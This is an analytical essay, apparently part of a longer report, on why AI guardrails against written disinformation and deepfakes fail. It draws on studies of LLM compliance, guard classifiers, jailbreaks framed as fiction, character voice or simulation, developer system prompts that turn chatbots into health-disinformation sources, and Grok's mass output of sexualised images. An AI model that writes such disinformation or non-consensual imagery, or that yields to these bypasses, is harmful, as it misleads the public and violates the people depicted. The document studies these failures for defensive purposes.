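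In English, Llama wrote the requested article for 65.6% of the prompts about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, though the correlation was modest, at about −0.35. Compliance also varied with the language of the request. In the smaller, hand-labelled test, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. Both models date from 2024.

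In tests of newer models, Kaneko and colleagues also found the strongest defences for news about the United States, although their abstract states the opposite. Translating other countries' articles and instructions into English did not make the output significantly less harmful. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem just by translating every request into English before checking it, and the safeguard also has to cover news about the country concerned.

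Compliance also depended heavily on the target of the false claim. In English, Llama complied with 40.7% of requests about public figures such as celebrities, 57.5% about politicians, 77.4% about countries and 87.5% about religious groups. This pattern looks more like the result of a rule against defaming individuals than a rule against falsehood.

### What guard models flag

Separate classifiers showed a similar pattern when Khan and colleagues ran the 669,280 prompts through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The first two generations flagged about 10% of them or less in every language. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% in English and between 31.9% and 50.3% in six other languages, but only 9.1% in Igbo, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak.

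Khan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a new category for defamation. The classifier still passed many false claims about the economy, public health and government policy, because no category covered them. One was that the number of full-time jobs in the United States fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency. Anyone can check this against official statistics, but it defames no one and does not clearly belong to any other category, such as elections.

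A broad rule did worse. The researchers gave ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, a written policy against claims that are demonstrably false, contradict the scientific consensus or promote conspiracy theories without evidence. It flagged between 0% and 6% of prompts, depending on the language. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, a rule against false claims does not give a classifier the facts it needs to recognise them.

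The flag rates also do not show that Llama Guard 3 can tell true claims from false ones. A request for an accurate report of a politician's bribery conviction contains a damaging claim about a named person, much as a request for a false report would. To test whether the classifier can tell them apart, researchers would have to run true and false claims about the same people through it and compare the flag rates.

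Even the test's labels are uncertain. One of the false claims behind it is that tariffs are a tax cut for Americans, which a fact-checker attributed to Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary. The prompt based on it asks for an article about how Leavitt said this. If she did say it, the article could be accurate even though the remark is wrong. Changing the countries in a false claim can also make it true. Two of the researchers checked 50 random prompts and agreed that the claims in two of them could be true. At that rate, about 27,000 of the 669,280 prompts might not ask for a falsehood, though a sample of 50 is too small for a reliable estimate.

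### When an application's developer is the attacker

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, August 2025) examines attacks in which the person who sets up a chatbot uses it to misinform the people who ask it questions. The researchers configured five models through developer interfaces: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and Grok Beta. In the system prompt, they told each model to give false answers to health questions in a formal, scientific tone. They then asked each model ten questions, twice each.

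Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four of the models gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude gave them eight times. Twenty answers per model to ten questions is a small sample, but the difference between 8 and 20 is too large to be due to chance alone.

Nobody had to disguise the request, so this was closer to a gap in the safeguards' coverage than to a bypass. The instruction hierarchy protects developers from hostile users, but a model also needs limits that developers cannot override if it is to protect users from a hostile developer. Claude's 12 other answers suggest that it had such limits but applied them inconsistently. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), Modi said this partial resistance proved that effective safeguards were technically achievable.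 He also said his team had found public tools in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, that were already giving out health disinformation.

### Safeguards that users bypassed

Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, tested 109 jailbreak prompts written by GPT-3.5. The prompts were meant to elicit support for three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver is a safe remedy for babies and other vulnerable people, and that the pandemic was a hoax. The researchers ran each prompt three times on three models. Llama 3.1 8B produced misinformation in 89% of runs, GPT-3.5 in 86% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81%.

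These rates overstate how easily a typical jailbreak attempt would succeed, because the researchers kept rewriting prompts until each one worked on GPT-3.5. The high rates on the other two models are more informative, since they show that attacks developed on one company's model often worked on another's. But all three models were already old or fairly small when the audit appeared in August 2025.

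Some later models did much better. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues, who also ran the *Annals* study, sent each of six chat services 30 direct requests and 60 indirect ones through ordinary accounts. They report the results in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026). The table gives the number of answers, out of 30, that presented a false health claim as fact.

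| Service and model | Direct request | Request in a character's voice | Request framed as fiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini's results clearly show a bypass. It refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests. Grok's main problem was that it wrote 19 false answers in response to direct requests, so its safeguards either did not cover these claims or worked unreliably. Protecting Grok against indirect requests would not have prevented those 19 answers.

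ChatGPT and Claude each produced no disinformation in 90 attempts. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% on similar requests. The result is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because the researchers used a fixed set of prompts from a 2023 study. It also does not show that the weakness in the *Annals* study is gone, because ordinary users of these services cannot write the system prompt.

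Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney described a similar bypass in September 2025. A commercial model refused to write disinformation about Australian political parties but agreed when they presented the task as a simulation. They connect this to shallow alignment, the tendency of safety training to affect mainly the first few words of an answer. Their article had not been peer reviewed, and they don't identify the model or report the number of attempts, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

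In Tian and Rizoiu's example, a model whose safeguards had been bypassed wrote a campaign that portrayed the Labor Party's policy on superannuation, Australia's system of private pensions, as a "quasi inheritance tax". Tian and Rizoiu call this false, and it may well be false as a description of the law. But an opposition politician could use the same phrase in a speech to express an opinion about whom the policy would hurt. Blocking the phrase would therefore favor one side of a legitimate political argument.

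### Misinformed models and misinformed checkers

A model can also spread falsehoods when no one intends to deceive. Researchers put invented medical details into questions for chatbots, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The chatbots routinely elaborated on them, explaining conditions or treatments that do not exist. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly. Refusal training would not help a patient who asks such a question, because the request itself is harmless.

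The same weakness matters to anyone who wants to use a model as a guardrail, because a checker that classifies a falsehood as true will let it through. Hussain and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such checkers. Gemini's judgments matched a human reviewer's on all 20 of the jailbreak responses they used to choose a judge model, GPT-3.5's matched on 19, and Llama's on only 10. When the task also included judging whether a response endorsed the false claim and how far it obeyed the request, agreement fell to 85% for both Gemini and GPT-3.5.

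Agreement on 20 examples is weak evidence, because a judge that errs up to about 14% of the time could still get all 20 right by luck. The researchers learned more by running Gemini on 2,476 Reddit posts. On a sample of 200 posts, it agreed with human labels 95.5% of the time, but most of the posts were harmless, so high agreement was fairly easy to achieve. Gemini flagged 160 of the 2,476 as misinformation, and the researchers judged 20 of those flags, or one in eight, to be mistakes. These included sarcasm classified as sincere claims, people's accounts of their own treatment classified as medical advice, and four accurate posts about mpox.

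Hussain and colleagues then trained simpler classifiers to sort the text. The classifiers distinguished jailbreak responses from accurate Reddit posts with 99.3% accuracy, and from misinformation that people had posted on Reddit with 99.0% accuracy. Since the jailbreak responses and the Reddit misinformation both contained false claims, the classifiers must have relied on something other than falsehood to tell them apart, most likely the tidy style of machine-written text. Accuracy fell to 86.5% when the classifiers had to separate true posts from false ones and people had written both. That figure is more useful for judging a guardrail, because a chat model writes in the same machine style whether its claims are true or false.

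The same doubt applies to a promising result from Kaneko and colleagues. They asked models to judge whether articles were fake, using real articles and fake ones the models had written from them. Even GPT-5 scored only 68.2, where guessing would score 50. Classifiers trained on the internal activations of open-weight models scored between 66.0 and 82.6. The researchers conclude that the models' activations indicate falsehood more reliably than their answers do. But all the fake articles were written by models and all the true ones came from news outlets, so these classifiers too may have learned to detect machine writing. A fairer test would have the model rewrite the true articles as well.

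Looking up the facts is a more direct approach. Khan and colleagues built a system that searched the web for each claim, gave a model the five most relevant documents and let the request through only if the model judged that the documents supported the claim. This cut the writing of false articles by up to 53%, but the system also blocked many of the 400 test requests based on true claims. It tended to treat a lack of evidence as evidence against a claim. It was usually more accurate when it searched in the language of the country concerned, but it did poorly in Igbo, which has much less material online. Such a check would probably reject a true story that only a village newspaper has covered, and it might accept a false one that many websites have copied.

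### Narrower rules

Supporters of guardrails can reply that blocking some misinformation doesn't require a definition of all of it. A developer can write rules for particular harms, much as Anthropic lists prohibited chemistry without defining every dangerous use of knowledge. Such rules could plausibly cover false claims about how to vote in a named election, impersonation of real organisations, and health claims that contradict settled science.

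The evidence that misinformation can be defined well enough to block is strongest for health claims. The 2025 test by Modi and colleagues covered six, including that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Two reviewers independently classified the answers and agreed on every one. People can evidently agree on what counts as failure for claims like these, and the results for ChatGPT and Claude show that a model can learn to refuse without a general theory of truth.

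Even so, some borderline cases are hard to classify. The reviewers did not count an answer as disinformation if it included a clear disclaimer, but a user can delete the disclaimer before posting. They also counted stories that presented a false claim as fact, though a novelist might have good reason to write one. A developer has to decide in advance how to treat both cases, and either choice will let some harmful text through or block some legitimate writing.

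Rules about elections are easy to check when they concern official facts. A company could compare every statement about dates, polling places or eligibility with the election office's list. If a tool only displayed entries from that list, ordinary code could guarantee that it never showed any other date. A chat model is harder to constrain because it can mislead voters without stating a date, for instance by telling them they still have plenty of time.

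To prevent impersonation, a rule could stop a model from writing in the name of an election office or newspaper unless the account belongs to that organisation. This works because it adds information about who is asking. The rule would block a statement forged in a real newspaper's name, but not one attributed to a newspaper the user had invented.

All three rules would allow the message about Maria Lopez, whoever posted it. They would also miss the claim about full-time jobs, the "quasi inheritance tax", true statements that mislead by omission, and any rumour too new to have a rule. Propagandists can choose their subjects, so some would move to whatever the rules left out. The rules would still be worth having if the claims they covered did the most damage. A false polling date can make someone miss a vote, and a false cure can lead to a death, whereas opponents can publicly answer a slanted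 description of a pension policy.

Khan and colleagues suggest a much broader rule, under which models would write news only when reliable sources confirm it and would have to cite those sources. Verified journalists could be exempt. The rule would cover new rumours without anyone having to list them, but it would inherit the faults of the web search it depends on. It would also keep a local blogger without press credentials from using a model to report something first.

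### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about how much real disinformation breaks rules that can be written down, and researchers could measure that. They could mix 1,000 posts from influence campaigns that social media companies have already exposed with 1,000 ordinary posts on the same subjects. Reviewers from several countries and political parties would apply the written rules to the text alone, while a second group would also see who ran the accounts and how the posts spread. If both groups reached nearly the same verdicts, the text would contain most of the information a guardrail needs. If their verdicts differed greatly, no guardrail that reads only text could identify disinformation well enough to block it.

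The test would also put a ceiling on what refusals can achieve. Let $c$ be the share of campaign posts that break a written rule, and let $r$ be the share of requests for such posts that a model refuses even under attack. If the campaigns wrote all their posts with that model and didn't adapt, the share that its refusals would stop is

$$c\times r.$$

If $c$ is 80% and $r$ is 95%, the model would stop 76% of the posts, and work on jailbreaks would be well worth funding. If $c$ is 20% and $r$ is still 95%, the model would stop 19%, and perfect jailbreak resistance would raise that only to 20%.

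To measure $r$ properly, testers would send each request in plain form before trying to jailbreak the model, so that they could tell a gap in coverage from a bypass. They would ask honest questions about the same subjects to find where the model was misinformed. They would also need to report how many of the ordinary posts the model refused to write. Repeating the test in languages such as Igbo and Urdu would show whether a rule that works in English also works in other languages. The main weakness would be the sample, because exposed campaigns may be cruder than undetected ones, for which $c$ could be lower.

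## How safeguards against deepfakes fail

A rule against deepfakes can forbid making a realistic picture, video or recording of a real person without that person's consent, so it doesn't need to define falsehood. But to enforce the rule, a product has to identify the person and determine whether they consented, and a user's request seldom contains reliable information about either.

### From request to picture

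An image generator usually handles a request in four stages, though some products reorder or omit stages. First, a language model reads the request and often adds detail, such as a coat, a street and a camera angle for "a politician in the rain". Second, a filter checks the wording. Third, the generator makes the picture, usually with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the description. Finally, another filter checks the finished picture, or selected frames of a video. Voice products work in much the same way, except that the user supplies a script and a sample of the voice that should read it.

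The language model's refusals have the same gaps that safety training leaves in any chat model. The filter on the wording can block a president's name but miss a description of the president's job that identifies the same person. If the user uploads a photograph of someone and asks for different clothes, nothing in the wording identifies that person.

A generator can also add content the user never asked for. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* describes Gizmodo's review of a permissive mode in Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. Prompts about women frequently produced topless or nude figures without any explicit request, while men appeared in only mild undress, even when the prompts were otherwise identical. Checking the wording of the prompts could not have prevented this because the wording was harmless.

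A filter on the output can check an image for nudity or blood, but not for the subject's consent. A picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she posed for it or software replaced her clothes.

### Grok at the turn of 2026

In late December 2025, users of X, which xAI owns, began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. The investigation is one of three attempts to count how many were sexualised. The others are by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, and by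 Bouchaud (2026), who wrote *Grok Unleashed* for the research organisation AI Forensics.

| Count | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | Random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

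All three used AI models to classify the images, and none could establish who had consented. CCDH counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear, which would include people who asked Grok to alter their own photographs. The totals are therefore good evidence of an enormous number of sexualised images, but not of how many were non-consensual deepfakes. They also exclude images made in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse material, reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

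The best-known estimate is that Grok produced over 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children in eleven days. CCDH reached it by scaling up a sample to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but the count doesn't support that because CCDH's definition of sexualised images included swimwear. But some images were far worse. Bouchaud documented Grok complying with explicit sexual requests about a photograph that a teenager had posted of herself.

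Few of these users needed a jailbreak, because Grok complied with plain requests. Vergnolle concludes that its guardrails had been removed or never built. She cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok. Some of her other evidence comes from undecided lawsuits, but the volume of images alone shows that no effective safeguard was in place.

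Even a crude safeguard might have helped. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok came from someone other than the original poster. If Grok had altered a photograph only for the account that posted it, X could have stopped most of these requests without face recognition. However, the figure includes questions to Grok as well as requests for images, and a determined user could have saved the photograph and reposted it, though that takes more effort than typing a reply.

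### What changed after the outcry

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports another gap. One would expect such gaps in a rule about particular clothes and victims.

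The first restrictions also did not cover Grok's app and website. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot in two rounds in January. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the subjects had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

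The reporters in this test didn't bypass any safeguards either. They told the chatbot that the person in the photograph had not consented, so the usual excuse that a model cannot know about consent does not apply. In 17 of the first 45 cases, they also said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Because a user who admits to lacking consent is the easiest kind to refuse, the other chatbots' refusals show that they had a safeguard, but not that it would withstand a user who claimed to be the person in the photograph.

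Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* says Reuters could not tell whether xAI had altered the system.

Later evidence suggests a real but incomplete improvement. NewsX reports that NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real people on X in a month, and that users were getting around the new safeguards with particular prompts and methods. NBC's count is a minimum, covering only the images its reporters found, so it is not comparable with the January estimates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told WIRED in June 2026 that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Complaints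 about tighter moderation from users of deepfake forums offer some confirmation. WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's site, and users could still get graphic content by avoiding explicit words.

By this stage, the safeguards were failing because people bypassed them. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard, a security company, had got Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts with a prompt that did not openly ask for them. The same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

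Both accounts can be true, since a prompt that works on 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row. Without a success rate, nobody outside Mindgard can judge how serious the jailbreak was. Mindgard's founder said that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, but the images described in the report did not show identifiable real people. The finding is therefore evidence about Grok's filters for sex and violence, and it only suggests that Grok's protection of likenesses might also fail.

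Regulators have acted more slowly than the filters have changed. In early January, a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal (Fortune, 2026), but the Commission's investigation of X was still unresolved in December. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, listed no finding on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in mid-October, nine months after the case opened. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. It says that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, nevertheless agreed in talks to block images of real people in revealing clothing there. Ofcom dates that block to around January, when Reuters was still getting such images, so the block either came after Reuters's test or did not work reliably.

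### False events without real faces

OpenAI took more precautions with Sora 2, a video generator it released in September 2025. It barred depictions of public figures without their consent and put a visible watermark on every video. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 20 recent false claims, described each to Sora as if it were true, and tried up to two rewordings if Sora refused. They left out claims about named officials because OpenAI's policy already covered those.

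Sora made a video for 11 of the claims at the first attempt. No safeguard blocked these videos, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid misleading people through impersonation or fraud. Sora initially refused the other nine claims, but rewording bypassed the safeguards for five of them. If Sora had kept refusing those five, the total would have fallen only from 16 to 11, so gaps in coverage mattered more than jailbreaks, as in the tests of written false news.

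With a sample of only twenty claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The refusals were also hard to explain. Sora would not show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, yet three Sora videos that people cited as proof of similar police actions had already drawn millions of views. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) adds that researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* had made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, although Sora's terms prohibited content that promotes violence.

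Most of the videos showed an invented newsreader announcing the false story. Because of how Rubinson and Chomnalez chose their claims, a perfect ban on unauthorised likenesses would probably have stopped few or none of the 16. Such a ban protects people from being imitated, but it does little for viewers who see a fake election official tear up ballots, since the official need not resemble a real person.

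Sora's likeness filter blocked requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, but on 10 October a description of his role produced videos that looked like him. The same request failed on several accounts five and six days later, as did similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, so OpenAI may have fixed the gap by then. The visible watermark was a weaker safeguard. A free tool removed it in about four minutes, and in a separate NewsGuard test, Grok failed to identify 30% of Sora videos as AI-made even with the watermark in place.

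### Consent checks for voices

The words spoken in a cloned voice often don't reveal fraud, because they can be ordinary. "Hello, it's me, I've lost my phone" becomes fraud only when a stranger says it in a daughter's voice. A filter that blocked such scripts would also block much of everyday speech, so the safeguard has to apply to the voice.

Some services only ask customers to tick a box confirming that they have the right to clone a voice. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, and four of them let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio after ticking such a box. These four products had no technical safeguard to bypass. A tick-box may help a court decide who is to blame, but it does not stop a person who is willing to lie.

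In a stronger check, the speaker must read out a sentence that the service has just chosen. Software compares that recording with the sample and makes the clone only if the voices match. An old interview or voicemail is no longer enough, because it will not contain the sentence. The check still depends on two classifiers, one for whether the voices belong to the same person and one for whether the new recording came from a live speaker or another cloning tool.

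Suppose the comparison wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors and the check for live speech misses 5% of synthetic recordings. Someone who reads the sentence in their own voice has a 0.1% chance of success. Someone who already has a good clone from elsewhere will probably pass the comparison, so their chance is close to 5%. The developer should therefore report the 5% figure, even though 0.1% sounds much better.

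### Removing a concept from the generator

Instead of checking what goes in and comes out, a developer can try to make the generator unable to draw something. Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, do this by retraining. At each step, a diffusion model looks at a noisy image $x$ and predicts the noise in it. Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the original model's prediction without any description and $\epsilon(x,c)$ its prediction with a description $c$, such as "nudity". The difference between the two is what steers the picture towards nudity. The method trains a new model to predict

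$$\epsilon_{new}(x,c)=\epsilon(x)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. If the original prediction for one pixel is 2 without the description and 5 with it, and $\eta$ is 1, the new target is $2-3=-1$. The description used to push the prediction up by 3 and now pushes it down by 3, so asking for nudity steers the picture away from it.

Concept erasure changes how an image model responds to a description without necessarily removing the concept from the model. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) examined seven erasure methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them without altering the retrained models. In *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested erased models with visual context as well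 as words, because a model can resist hostile wording and still retain the concept. The weakness resembles shallow alignment in language models.

Erasing named people from the model would have protected few of Grok's victims. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images. An ordinary person's face reaches the generator in the uploaded photograph, whether or not the model ever learned it. Removing nudity would protect everyone equally, but much of what Grok made involved bikinis and underwear, which a model must be able to draw to depict a beach or a clothing catalogue.

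### Blocking faces and verifying consent

Developers can also compare faces directly. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and declares a match when two lists are close enough. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers one time in a million, which is very good. A service that checks each picture of a face against $N$ protected people will then block a harmless picture with probability

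$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N.$$

With a list of 10,000 celebrities, the service would wrongly block about 1% of requests, which a developer could accept. With ten million people on the list, it would wrongly block over 99.99%, so a block list can protect celebrities but not the general public.

The same arithmetic means nobody can guarantee that a synthetic face resembles no real person. A face the generator invents will match about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people by this standard. The rule therefore has to cover how the picture was made, such as whether the user supplied a photograph or asked for a particular person.

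Verified consent avoids the long list by refusing every face unless its owner has agreed. A user records a short live video, and the service edits a photograph only if the face in it matches the recording. Each face then needs one comparison instead of ten million, and a random stranger's photograph gets through one time in a million. Photographs of the user's twin or close relatives would get through more often. A photograph can also get through if the software fails to detect a face in it. If the software misses one face in 200, that error is 5,000 times as common as a false match, so the protection depends mainly on how reliably the software detects faces.

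OpenAI built something similar into Sora, which let users upload their own likeness as a "cameo". OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez that it applied extra safeguards to any video with a cameo, but their test did not measure how well these worked. People may also consent to some scenes and not others. Someone who lets friends put her in a dance video has not agreed to appear in one where she takes a bribe. The developer could ask her to approve each finished video before anyone else receives it. This would leave the judgement to the one person who knows what she agreed to, but it would add considerable delay.

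A guarantee for all inputs is possible if the developer gives up enough features. A generator that accepts no photographs cannot undress the person in one, whatever the user types. Ordinary code can enforce this restriction completely, because it doesn't have to recognise faces, clothes or intentions. Most people would then be safe from deepfakes made with that product, since the generator could produce a likeness of someone absent from its training data only by accident. Famous people would still depend on fallible filters, because the generator has learned their faces from its training data and a description can be enough to reproduce them.

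If a product rejected all uploaded photographs, nobody could use it to restore a grandparent's portrait or change the background of a family photograph. Developers who want to keep those uses can have code check that every uploaded photograph has a record of consent before the generator receives it, much as CaMeL checks who may read a file. The code can guarantee that the record exists, but developers still have to rely on a face matcher to determine whether it belongs to the person in the picture.
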